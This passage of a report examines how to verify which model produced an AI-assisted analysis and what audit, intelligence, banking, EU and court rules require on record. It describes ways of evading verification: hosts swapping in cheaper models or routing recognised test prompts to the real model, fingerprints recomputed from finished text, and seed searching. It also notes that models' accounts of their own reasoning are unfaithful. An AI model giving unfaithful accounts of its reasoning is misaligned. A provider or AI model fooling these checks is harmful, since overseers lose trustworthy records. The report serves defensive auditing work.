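| Hardware attestation | Approved software ran with particular weights | Trust in the chip maker, hashes of the software and weights | Usually a few per cent more time |

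### Activation fingerprints

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes to produce its token scores. A provider can save a compact fingerprint of them during generation, and a checker with the weights can recompute it from the finished text.

*TOPLOC* (2025) presents a method that records the positions and values of the largest activations in a model's final layer. The record takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 48 kilobytes for the shipping trace. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes using the method while training a model on computers the organisers didn't control. Checking an output was up to 100 times faster than generating it, and the organisers could save more time by checking only random batches, because participants didn't know which ones would be checked.

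The TOPLOC paper reports 100% accuracy and no false positives in detecting changes to the model, prompt or number format. Karvonen and colleagues counter that TOPLOC's single threshold misses small changes such as quantisation. But when they trained a classifier on TOPLOC's fingerprints, it detected 4-bit weights within a few tokens, so the threshold seems to be the problem. Their version, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activations by projecting them onto a few random directions. It detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens and needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

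### Could have written it, or did write it

A more basic limitation is that activation fingerprints show only that the stated model processed the text, not that it generated it. A host could generate the answer with a cheap model, run the stated model over the finished text once, and save the fingerprints from that pass. An analyst with the weights could write the paragraph dismissing the 2021 filing themselves and do the same. The fingerprints would match in both cases. Karvonen and colleagues call this proof of "reconstructability", as opposed to "generation authenticity".

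A fixed seed greatly narrows the possible outputs. In the earlier example, the model could have written any of the three words, but with that seed it would have picked "possibly".

Even so, an analyst can search for a seed that gives the answer they want. If one run in 20 ends in "unlikely", an analyst who wants that answer will find it after 20 attempts on average, and the chosen run will pass Token-DiFR because the stated model did produce it. The records office could prevent this by issuing the seed before the session starts and requiring the analyst to file the run made with it.

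Checking the text alone also cannot establish when or where the computation took place. Song accepts the same limit for his proofs, which show that the provider holds a valid record of the computation but not which GPU ran it. He argues that recomputing a valid record later would cost at least as much as doing the work honestly. Cheating would therefore save no money, but an analyst under investigation might still be willing to pay for a record made afterwards.

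### Tests that need only the answers

A customer without access to a model's weights can compare a service's answers with those of a trusted reference. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a two-sample test. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from both sources and checks whether the two sets differ more than chance would explain. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security methods, the best-known version needed about ten answers per prompt and had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically caught an altered model about three times in four.

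These tests are easier to evade than Token-DiFR. Song cites evidence that equality testing fails when a provider substitutes another model in 20% or fewer of its responses. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which identifies models from the distribution of their one-token answers, considers hosts that recognise published test prompts and send them to the real model. How well the tests work also depends on the model. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a simple text classifier separated 4-bit from 16-bit answers perfectly for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but hardly better than chance for the 8-billion-parameter version.

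The main problem for an audit is that a test measures the service only on the day of the test, so a test on 10 June can't authenticate an answer from 3 March.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof lets someone check a computation without repeating it or seeing the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights. The provider then expresses the model's arithmetic as equations and proves that the output satisfies them. The checker saves work by testing random combinations of the equations. For example, to check a claimed matrix product $AB = C$, they can pick a random vector $r$ and compare $A(Br)$ with $Cr$, which takes far less computation than multiplying the matrices. A proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing about the weights.

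In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues called such proofs impractical, citing an estimate of 18 days for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. A year later, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents. Part of the difference comes from progress, which Solberg estimates as a 40- to 64-fold improvement per parameter and token. The older estimate was also too high because it assumed a complete new proof for every token. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg warns that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so they suit audits of open models.

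Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, hides the weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. Producing the proof takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU work as running the model normally. Anthropic doesn't guarantee that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code all match.

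Sable and FlashProve both prove the output of an integer version of the model, which avoids differences in rounding. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same top token as the 16-bit original at only 86.3% of positions. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the top choice of FlashProve's integer model at every token. An honest provider would therefore have to serve the integer version or accept a looser check.

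Song's system instead checks random samples of the ordinary floating-point computation, within a tolerance for rounding. At its default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass. Stricter settings take longer, and proving one response from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters already took about 100 times as long as generating it. The security argument for the fastest version is incomplete.

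The shipping analysis would be hard for any of these systems to prove, because a proof has to cover the prompt as well as the answer. The 12 documents and the trace come to about 166,000 tokens, while Solberg's longest test used 16,384. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) gives published proving times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. At those rates, proving the session would take between 55 minutes and 42 hours, and probably longer, since the computation for attention grows faster than the length of the text.

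### Attestation by secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at the start, and anyone can trace the signature back to the manufacturer (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026).

An auditor also needs evidence linked to the weights and the answer. In one design from *Attestable Audit* (2026), an open-source server inside the protected area computes a hash of the secret weights and adds it to the signed evidence. The auditor can trust the hash because they can read the server's code. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes a signature that covers the model, system prompt, inputs and output together, which is what a session record needs.

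*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts the overhead of this protection below 7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and close to zero for a 70-billion-parameter one. Song cites a higher figure, 15.4%, for a GPU that handles one request at a time. He also objects that attestation shifts trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware, and doesn't cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, both of which Anthropic uses.

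An attestation can be valid even when the approved software contains a bug like the compiler fault of August 2025, because the software's hash will still match the approved one.

### What a customer of a closed model can establish

Suppose the analyst used a closed commercial model on 3 March. The reviewer has neither the weights nor a usable seed, so they can't run Token-DiFR or check activation fingerprints. *From Models to Services* notes that equality tests on a closed model can only compare the service with its own past answers. If the analyst bought access through a reseller, the reviewer could also compare the reseller's service with the developer's, but only as the two services are now.

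The provider could run Token-DiFR on its own traffic. That would help it find accidental faults, although the customer would have to trust its report. A provider's signature on each response would prevent the analyst from changing the answer unnoticed, but as Song points out, a signed receipt comes from the very party whose honesty is in question. A proof or an attestation would be stronger, but the provider has to offer it. When FlashProve came out, Anthropic had announced no plans to use it in its products, according to Mint's *What is FlashProve?*

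A proof that the answer came from the stated model might not cover the reasoning in the file. Song's first version excludes text from other models, including reasoning summaries, unless the provider commits to those models separately. Anthropic's summaries are text of this kind, so the reviewer could have proof of where the answer came from but not of where the reasoning summary came from.

### Why origin is not quality

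A judgement can be right even if the recorded output fails the check. Solberg's integer versions of two Qwen3 models often chose different tokens from the originals, but scored within 1.6 percentage points of them on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. A compressed model might also interpret the 2021 filing correctly.

Passing a check doesn't show that a judgement is right, either. If the stated model misspelled the owner's surname in its fifth search, Token-DiFR, a zero-knowledge proof and a hardware attestation would all confirm that the misspelling came from that model. Song also says that his proofs don't guarantee that tool results are true.

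## What existing rules for analytic work already require

No general rule required the analyst to keep the March record or the reviewer to run 20 replays. The duties depend on who employs the analyst, and the question about the shipping firm could come from an intelligence agency, an auditor checking a client's business partners, a bank or a university researcher. Most of the rules in these fields predate language models that write out their reasoning, so people have to work out how the old wording applies.

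### US intelligence: judgements and sources

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets common rules for the US intelligence agencies. Its *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015) covers how analysts reach and express judgements, and its *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206, 2015) covers how they cite evidence. Neither mentions AI, although analysts already use it. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) describes a ChatGPT-style tool that the CIA launched to give its analysts better access to open sources.

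Under ICD 203, a finished product should identify the sources and methods behind its judgements, explain its uncertainties, separate reported facts from assumptions, and assess plausible alternatives. It should explicitly state any assumption its argument depends on and explain what follows if that assumption is wrong. In the shipping case, the meaning of "control" is such an assumption, so an agency that followed the directive would have had to define the word in March.

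The directive also requires analysts to express likelihood using one of two sets of seven terms, each tied to a range of probabilities. "Probably" means 55% to 80%, and "unlikely" means 20% to 45%. "Possibly" is in neither set, so an agency could not publish it as an estimate of likelihood. A model may write "probably" without having estimated a probability between 55% and 80%, so the analyst has to decide whether the evidence justifies one. The share of finished replays that ended in "probably", 69%, falls in that range only by coincidence.

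Under another ICD 203 standard, a product should state whether its major judgements differ from those in earlier published analysis and explain how new information or different reasoning led to the current judgements. Suppose an agency published "probably" in March and a new session in June gives "unlikely". If the only cause is a different random draw, the agency has no new information to report and no reason to prefer the second chain of reasoning to the first. ICD 203 doesn't require a rerun, but it might be impossible to explain the change honestly without frozen replays.

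Each agency must evaluate its products against these standards, and ODNI reviews products from all the agencies and reports its findings to Congress. The evaluators judge the product, and the directive sets no retention period for working records, so a well-sourced, well-argued assessment could pass even if nobody kept a record of the AI session behind it.

ICD 206 is more concrete and requires analysts to add a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source directly or a specific part of the analysis depends on one. The endnote must identify the source precisely enough for a reader with the right access to retrieve it, and should point to the most original suitable source. For the shipping firm, the endnote should cite the filing rather than the model's summary of it.

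ICD 206 requires an agency to keep a record of any source it cites that could change or disappear, such as a web posting, phone conversation or chat transcript, for at least one year. If the product states how long its judgements remain valid, the agency must keep the source information for that period or five years, whichever is shorter. The product itself becomes a document of record with no stated expiry date. So a register page that the analyst cited on 3 March should still be on file on 10 June.

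ICD 206 probably wouldn't require the analyst to cite the misspelled search. Endnotes cover sources that the analysis depends on, and the directive forbids adding optional references to show how widely the analyst looked. If the answer relied on the empty result, for example to claim that the owner had no other holdings, the analyst would have to cite it. But if the model continued without using or mentioning the result, the analyst could comply fully with ICD 206 and leave no sign of the search.

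The sourcing rules also apply only to types of product that agencies list as covered and send to readers outside the agency, so they do not cover internal notes. In an emergency, an agency may publish a product without full sourcing and reissue it within 30 days.

### Citing a model as a source

In December 2024, ODNI signed a supplementary standard, ICS 206-01, for publicly and commercially available information. According to Federal News Network, the standard explains how to cite AI-generated reporting and generative AI systems, and it replaced a 2017 document that was never public.

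Pangea Research, which publishes guidance for open-source investigators, says the new standard treats AI tools like other sources. A citation should give a reader enough detail to judge what the tool contributed and how far to trust it. The standard keeps ICD 206's requirement to retain records of rapidly changing sources for at least one year after the agency issues the product.

A sample from the software vendor Babel Street names an invented AI platform and quotes the prompt in full. The June reviewer could learn from it what the analyst asked, but not which version of the model answered.

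A citation is also poorly suited to recording a session with 12 documents and nine tool calls. An analyst who quotes the model's answer can describe the model in the citation. But if the model only helped find the filings, the analyst will properly cite the filings, and those citations won't show which other filings the model set aside. ICD 203's requirement to describe methods might fill this gap, but its text lets the agency decide how much detail to require.

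### The intelligence directive on AI

ODNI also has a directive specifically on AI, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or ICD 505. The outgoing director, Avril Haines, signed it on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. Several of its provisions bear on audits:

- Agencies must be able to audit their AI for performance and compliance, and must do so periodically. Their own staff must be able to verify the results.
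- Each agency must document its models in a central registry.
- Agencies must maintain traceability between the data that goes into AI and the outputs derived from it, "to the maximum extent practicable".
- Staff must be able to review, challenge and reject what the AI recommends.
- Recipients of intelligence data should learn when AI produced or substantially influenced it, unless security prevents this.

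The traceability rule comes closest to requiring a session record. An agency could reasonably read it as a duty to log which documents and search results reached the model. But the directive doesn't specify what the log must contain or how long to keep it, and the periodic audits cover systems, not individual answers. Agencies must also test for unexpected changes in performance. This could involve repeating a set of questions, but not the question behind a particular judgement.

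Except for its provision on risk management, ICD 505 doesn't cover AI that is free to the public if the agency uses it lawfully, unmodified and on the same terms as the public. A free chatbot used this way is therefore exempt from the traceability rule, even though it is the kind of product that lets an analyst save the least information.

The directive's legal status is uncertain. It implements a 2024 presidential memorandum, NSM-25, which President Trump revoked in June 2026 along with its "associated guidance", which could include ICD 505. However, ODNI still had the directive on its public list in July 2026, and its *Policies* page describes all intelligence policies as under review. Most likely, ICD 505 remains in force but some of its parts, such as the rules on impact assessments, refer to a framework that no longer exists. The provisions on audits, the registry and traceability don't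 rely on that framework.

### The 2026 presidential memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced NSM-25. Trump signed it on 5 June, according to the think tank CFR. It mostly aims to speed up the adoption of AI, but one clause requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company is able, without the government's knowledge and approval, to disable, degrade or "materially modify" an AI system that national security staff depend on.

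If providers need approval for each material change, the agency should have a dated list of changes, which the June reviewer could check instead of guessing from a chatbot's behaviour. The clause also covers what the company is able to do, not only what it promises. An agency could much more easily prevent unapproved changes to a model on its own servers than to a service whose provider can update it overnight.

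The White House doesn't define "materially modify". Replacing the weights would surely count. It is less clear whether smaller changes would, such as the lower reasoning effort and the 100-word limit that Anthropic introduced in spring 2026. Requiring approval also can't prevent accidental changes, such as those caused by Anthropic's serving bugs in 2025. And the clause doesn't require a provider to keep an old version running so that someone can repeat an analysis.

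The memorandum gave a federal committee on security systems and the White House budget office 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements. There seems to be no public report of the policy, though officials could have issued it without publicity. A classified annex was due the same day. Standard methods for testing national security AI were due for internal review a month later and might eventually include repeated runs. The memorandum defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", with no mention of giving the same answer twice.

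Individual departments have also written their own rules. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that has required software teams since 8 September 2026 to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test code. The instruction doesn't apply to analysts, so Pentagon programmers have a clearer duty to record the model version than Pentagon analysts who use the same model.

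A revised Department of Homeland Security directive gives the department's chief AI officer more discretion. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the directive covers the department's intelligence offices and lets the officer waive any of its requirements, provided the officer documents the technical and operational reasons. A later auditor could learn why a safeguard was missing, but wouldn't have any records the safeguard would have produced.

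### Audits of listed companies

Financial auditors have a much stricter rule. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard AS 1215, *Audit Documentation*, requires a file that an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the engagement could understand. From the file alone, that person must be able to establish:

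- what procedures the audit team carried out, when, how extensively and with what results;
- what evidence the team obtained and what it concluded;
- who did the work and who reviewed it, with the dates.

The newcomer in this test is in the same position as the June reviewer. Suppose an auditor used a model on 3 March to find out whether the shipping firm had undisclosed links to a client's director. The audit file could pass if it held the filings, the searches and the auditor's reasons for accepting the answer, but would fail if it contained only "probably". It wouldn't need the 6,000 tokens of reasoning, because the standard concerns audit procedures and evidence. The file must also include significant information that contradicts the final conclusion, so the team couldn't omit the 2021 filing for being inconvenient.

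Audit firms must keep the file for seven years, longer than the one year that ICD 206 requires for unstable sources. The PCAOB now gives them 14 days after releasing the audit report to assemble the final version, down from 45. After that they may add documents, with a date, a name and a reason, but may not delete any. The hash chain described earlier would be one way to prove that no documents were deleted.

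AS 1215 doesn't require anyone to repeat the work. But if the file doesn't show that the team performed a procedure, an oral explanation alone is not persuasive evidence that it did, though it can clarify written evidence. For example, an auditor who remembers that the model checked the register would still need the log to prove it.

The standard's requirement to name whoever performed the work is harder to apply to a model. The file can name the person who ran the session and the person who reviewed it. If both simply accepted the output, the names are accurate, but a reader learns little from them about how anyone reached the conclusion.

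### Bank models

Banks use statistical models to estimate losses, price loans and detect money laundering, and US regulators expect them to control the risk that a model is wrong or misused. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued the best-known guidance on this, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 11-7.

Under the 2011 text, documentation should be detailed enough that people unfamiliar with a model can understand how it operates, its limitations and its key assumptions. People independent of the model's development should validate it, monitor it over time and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. A bank that uses a vendor's model should obtain evidence that it works and have a plan in case the vendor withdraws it. The need for such a plan applies to commercial language models that may be available for only a year or two.

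This documentation covers a model rather than a single answer. Validators may rerun a model many times, but the guidance doesn't require them to reproduce the output behind a particular decision, and it sets no retention period for session records. The guidance also defines a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, which includes a system that produces a risk score for the shipping firm but may not include a chatbot that writes "probably". A bank should confirm with its regulator which version of the guidance applies and whether it covers generative AI, rather than rely on the 2011 wording alone.

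### Logging under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the main law in this area requiring automatic logs. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events throughout their lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Under Articles 19 and 26, companies that provide these systems and organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

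An event log need not contain a reasoning trace. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for the logs of certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Their logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. A log this specific would have exposed the misspelled surname, but no similar requirement applies to research into a company.

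Most analytic work probably isn't high-risk under the Act. The high-risk list includes scoring a person's creditworthiness, choosing job applicants and some police uses. A bank's use of a model would probably be high-risk if the model decided on an individual's loan, but probably not if the bank only asked it who controls a shipping firm.

The duties also don't apply yet. The EU's 2026 Omnibus law postponed the rules for high-risk uses on this list to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

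Intelligence agencies have a separate exemption. Article 2 excludes AI systems to the extent that anyone supplies or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies whether the operator is a public body or a contractor. If an agency later passes the system to the police for ordinary investigations, the exclusion does not cover that use.

### Machine-generated evidence in US courts

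Suppose the government tries to seize one of the firm's ships and offers the model's answer as evidence. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert witness must base an opinion on sufficient facts, use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the case. Opposing lawyers can question the expert, but not a model.

Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same reliability tests to machine-generated evidence when a party offers it without an expert. It would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary published the proposal for comment in August 2025. On the normal timetable, it couldn't take effect before 1 December 2027, and the judiciary may decide not to adopt it.

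The proposed text sets no retention period and doesn't require a rerun. But a party that kept no record of the session would struggle to show that the model used sufficient facts and applied a reliable method to them. Frozen replays could help show that the method was reliable, although 16 finished replays that split 11 to 5 would probably help the firm's lawyers more.

### Research journals and funders

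Journals mostly require disclosure. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, expects authors to say whether and how they used AI. It doesn't accept a chatbot as an author because a chatbot can't take responsibility for the work. The Nature journals have a similar policy but exempt light copy-editing from disclosure. The *Science* journals also require the name and version of the tool and the full prompt.

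Government research bodies use similar wording. The US Geological Survey's sample disclosure statements have spaces for each tool's name and version, with separate examples for summarising literature and analysing data. In one sample, the authors also confirm that they reviewed and approved every AI suggestion.

Funders' AI policies have focused on grant applications. The US National Science Foundation has encouraged applicants since 2023 to say how they used generative AI, and since September 2025 the National Institutes of Health has refused to consider applications substantially developed by AI. Neither policy covers how funded researchers should document their analyses. General federal grant rules require grantees to keep award records for three years after the final financial report, but they don't specify that these records include chatbot sessions.

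None of these policies requires anyone to rerun a session, and the AI system's name, its version and the prompt are not enough to do so. A reader who had those details for the March session would still lack the register's replies and the standing instructions. The guidelines by Baltes and colleagues require far more, but researchers have to follow them only if a journal or funder adopts them.

### Side by side

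| Rule | What it requires on record | Who must be able to follow it | Minimum retention | Rerun of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD 203 | Sources, assumptions, uncertainty and argument, in the product | Customers and evaluators | None stated | No |
| ICD 206 | Citations, plus copies of unstable sources | Readers with access | One year for unstable sources, up to five in some cases | No |
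| ICD 505 | Registry entry, audit results, traceable data | Agency staff | None stated | No, but periodic testing |
| NSPM-11 | Government approval of material changes | Not stated | None stated | No |
| AS 1215 | Procedures, evidence, conclusions, names and dates | An experienced auditor new to the engagement | Seven years | No |
| SR 11-7 (2011) | How the model works, its limits and assumptions | People unfamiliar with the model | None stated | No, but validation of the model |
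| EU AI Act | Automatic event logs for high-risk systems | Providers, users and regulators | Six months | No |
| Proposed Rule 707 | None directly; the party must show reliability | The judge | None | No |
| Journals | Tool and use, sometimes version and prompt | Editors and readers | Varies | No |

### Who can explain the judgement

One might expect all these rules to assume that a person made the judgement and can explain it later. Only some of them do.

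ICD 203 most clearly assumes that analysts know the reasoning behind their work, because it requires "awareness of their own assumptions and reasoning". An analyst who accepts a model's answer can be aware of their own reasons for accepting it, but not of everything that led the model to answer "probably". Research journals make a similar assumption when they hold authors responsible for every result.

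ICD 505 and NSPM-11 require less. ICD 505 holds staff accountable for analysis derived from AI and requires them to be able to challenge it. NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads accountable for the lawful use of AI. A person can meet either requirement without being able to explain how the model weighed one filing against another.

ICD 206 barely depends on the assumption, since a reader can open a cited filing whether a person or a model found it. SR 11-7 starts from the opposite case, in which software produces the estimate, and expects people to be able to document how the software works. That is reasonable for a loan formula but difficult for a closed language model. The AI Act's logging articles also concern what a machine did, though Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Article 86 lets people ask the organisation to explain the AI's role in some decisions that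 significantly affect them.

The proposed evidence rule is meant for cases where the assumption fails because no expert is there to answer questions. AS 1215 requires named people but doesn't rely on their memories. Even a fluent and sincere explanation wouldn't make up for a missing record. That makes it the best existing model for the June review, because if the reviewer asks why the March analysis set aside the 2021 filing, the analyst may be able to say only that the model did it.

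## What a standard for AI-assisted analysis would need

Even AS 1215 doesn't specify how often to rerun a model or what to do when the runs disagree. Intelligence agencies will soon face these questions more often. In April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). He expects analysts to work with AI "coworkers" in the coming years and eventually to manage teams of AI agents, but said the software won't do their thinking for them.

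### What the 2026 proposals would record

An article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* (June 2026) argues that generative AI already takes part in the thinking, because it affects how analysts frame a problem before they weigh any evidence. The article gives its author's views, not the agency's, and makes five recommendations to intelligence leaders:

1. Separate the AI's contributions from the human's, and describe the prompts that produced them.
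2. Enforce the techniques that keep human thinking central, such as devil's advocacy, alternative analysis and formal dissent.
3. Use several models together with human judgement, so that analysts don't all converge on one answer.
4. Train analysts to recognise a model's inventions, biases and overconfidence.
5. Keep audit logs, add validation steps, and review cases in which AI-derived judgements led to mistakes.

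These are aims more than rules. The article doesn't specify what an audit log must contain or who should read it.

*AI and expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a form of delegation. A policymaker can't sit in on another government's deliberations, so an intelligence service observes and interprets them instead. An analyst who asks a model to read 12 company documents delegates a second time, and the policymaker may not know it. A standard has to serve that policymaker as well as the analyst.

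Telling the policymaker that "AI was used" would not help much. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, objects that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped. He proposes a short record, kept during the work, that would let others check those choices. UC OSPO Network's *Who did the thinking* describes a review of 547 environmental science papers that used language models. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which methods it had suggested, or which suggestions the researchers had accepted, rejected or revised. In the shipping case, a short entry would have been enough: "The model proposed setting aside the 2021 filing as out of date. I agreed without looking for a later one."

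The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* goes much further and proposes making a searchable record of the whole assessment the main product, in place of the finished report. It was written by people who are building such a system. Analysts would enter each judgement as structured data when they make it, including how reliable a source is and how much weight it deserves. Nobody could revise an entry afterwards, so the organisation could later score it against what happened.

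The proposal suggests the Brier score for this. If an analyst gives an event probability $p$, the score is

$$(p - o)^2,$$

where $o$ is 1 if the event turns out to be true and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the analyst recorded "probably" as 0.7 and a court later found that the sanctioned person did not control the firm. The score would be 0.49. If the analyst could quietly change the entry to 0.4 after the ruling, the score would drop to 0.16.

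Many intelligence questions are never resolved, and a single score is weak evidence of an analyst's skill. The Cipher Brief's contributors claim only that their design makes accuracy measurable, not that it makes analysts more accurate, and they concede that they have no long track record yet. They record only human judgements because they don't consider a model's account of its own reasoning a faithful record of why it reached a conclusion. The experiments with planted hints support this view.

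### Controlled variation

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, propose recording less. They write about programming agents in regulated industries, and they think it is a mistake to ask whether two runs produce identical text. They ask which differences survive into later work. Their method lets the model vary freely within a bounded stretch of work and controls the point at which its result becomes official:

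1. Before the run, the team records the starting state, the prompt, the model version, the settings and the tools.
2. Also before the run, it decides which properties of the result matter to later work and what conditions the result must meet.
3. The model does the work, and nothing it produces is official yet.
4. A check compares the result with the conditions, and only a result that passes becomes official.
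5. The team keeps a "run artifact", which holds the starting state, the path the model took, the results of the check and the accepted state.

If $\pi$ is the function that picks out the properties that matter, two results $y$ and $y'$ are equivalent when $\pi(y) = \pi(y')$, even if their wording differs.

In the paper's example, an agent has to make a payment system reject invalid bank account numbers, and a check tests each run against seven conditions. The first run meets them all. The second uses a software library that isn't on the approved list, so the check rejects it even though the code may work. The third structures the code differently but meets all seven conditions and has the same relevant properties as the first, so the two count as equivalent. An auditor doesn't have to run the model again to find out why the team accepted a change.

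Before 3 March, the office could have set three conditions for the shipping question: "control" means the power to appoint most of the directors, every ownership claim links to a filing, and every register search spells the owner's name as his passport does. The fifth search would have failed the last condition on the day it ran.

The method protects only against problems that someone anticipated. Mandl and colleagues give the example of account numbers typed in lowercase. If no condition mentions them, one accepted version may allow them and another refuse them. Leaving "control" undefined creates the same kind of gap. Their conditions may also admit several different results, which they regard as a matter of robustness and not a failure of the check. That is tolerable for two working programs, but much less so if an analysis can pass whether it concludes "probably" or "unlikely".

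They recommend their approach mainly for work that is much easier to check than to produce, such as code with existing tests. When work is as hard to check as to produce, they say, the check depends on human judgement and the model is only an assistant. Deciding who controls a company is usually this hard to check.

### How much reproduction to demand

These proposals reflect an underlying disagreement about what a reviewer is entitled to. A reviewer could demand identical output, a complete record of the session, or an argument that a person can rebuild from the evidence without reading the model's trace.

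The case for identical output has improved, because batch-invariant kernels have made it achievable. If honest reruns always match, a single different token proves that something has changed. This would expose tampering that a hash chain can't. An analyst who changes "possibly" to "probably" before building the chain will have a perfectly valid chain, but a rerun from the recorded inputs would still give "possibly". Exact reruns also help with diagnosis. If the reviewer removes one document and the answer changes, the cause can't be random variation. (It could still be trivial, because any edit to the prompt shifts the scores slightly and may tip a close call.)

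Exact reruns are expensive because the organisation has to keep an open-weight model and the machines that ran it for as long as anyone might ask for a rerun. With a seven-year retention period, that means maintaining 2026 hardware until 2033. An exact rerun also repeats any error in the original, such as a misspelled surname, and doesn't show how often a different seed would have led to a different judgement, such as "possibly".

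Mandl and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Dhage made agents more repeatable by other means. Forcing the choice of tools and checking the outputs had mixed effects. When software also checked the model's plan against a fixed format before any tool call, the remaining variation disappeared in most configurations, though a plan can pass this check and still contain the wrong search term.

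One argument for requiring only a complete record is that it works for closed models and for models that no longer exist. Financial auditors already rely on records in this way. Mandl and colleagues argue for it explicitly, since their auditor needs to know why a result became official, not how to regenerate the tokens. The drawbacks are the risk to confidentiality and, above all, the time it takes to read the record. Even a flawless record of one session doesn't show whether the same question usually gets a different answer, and it can't contain reasoning that the provider withholds.

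The demand for an argument that a person can rebuild comes from the older tradition of handling human sources. The Cipher Brief's *If You Can Run a Spy, You Can Run AI* is by three people with careers in human intelligence. Two of them ran sources whose reports checked out for months, but the sources had been filling gaps with plausible inference and were eventually wrong. The article concludes that a source has to keep proving that it is reliable, and that a model should too. A reviewer who can reach "probably" from the filings without help doesn't need to trust the model, its provider or its trace.

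Requiring a person to retrace the reasoning is slow. The 12 documents run to about 120,000 words, which takes eight hours to read at 250 words a minute, and nobody could do the same for 12,000 documents. The requirement would also rule out a correct judgement that rests on a pattern too complicated for a person to retrace. Its worst weakness is that the reviewer works from the evidence in the file, so if the model never found a relevant filing, a careful reviewer can argue coherently from the remaining evidence and reach the same wrong answer.

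Reviewers should use the rebuilt argument to decide whether an analytic conclusion stands, because neither identical output nor a complete record establishes that the evidence supports it. They still need the record to see what the model searched for and what it set aside, and some reruns to see how much the answer varies by chance. Identical output is worth the effort mainly where somebody has a strong motive to falsify the record or the parties are likely to dispute what the model wrote.

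### Requirements graded by stakes

The scale below combines these proposals with the evidence on records, traces and reruns. No standards body has adopted it, and its numbers are debatable.

An organisation should first ask what the model did. *Disclosure is not documentation* considers a brief statement often sufficient when AI only corrected spelling or polished the language, and asks for a structured record otherwise. The International Science Council's draft principles for a global reporting standard (2026) also separate minor assistance from contributions that replace a researcher's decisions. If a model only corrected punctuation, one line is enough, even in a report to the president. If it affected the substance, the grade of record depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do and whether anyone could undo it.

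| | Low stakes | Medium stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical use | Deciding what to look at first | A published assessment or a routine business decision | A seizure, a prosecution, a listing under sanctions |
| Minimum record | Prompts, answer, model name and date, saved automatically | Also tool calls with results, documents, instructions, settings, failed attempts and a one-page decision record | Also a hash chain, with the last value held by someone else |
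| Version | The name that the provider reports | A dated snapshot | A dated snapshot or an open-weight model, fixed until the reruns are complete |
| Links from claims to evidence | The main claim | Every claim on which the judgement depends | Also the contrary evidence, with the reason for setting it aside |
| Frozen replays | None | 3 | 20 |
| Disagreement | A note if anyone saw it | Counts | Counts, the cause, and any human dissent |
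| Sign-off | The analyst | A second person who has opened the sources | A reviewer who has rebuilt the argument |
| Retention | While the answer is in use | At least one year | Seven years, or as long as anyone can challenge the decision |

Software has to record each AI session as it happens, because people can't reliably supply the record later. Research Information's *As AI adoption grows, how should research record it?* makes this point about researchers who use AI informally at many stages of a project. The software should save the text the model received, not only the names of the documents, because an analyst may paste in only the body of a report. Daniel Suitor of the AI vendor Legion Intelligence says in ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle* that the analyst then knows what is missing, but the reviewer doesn't.

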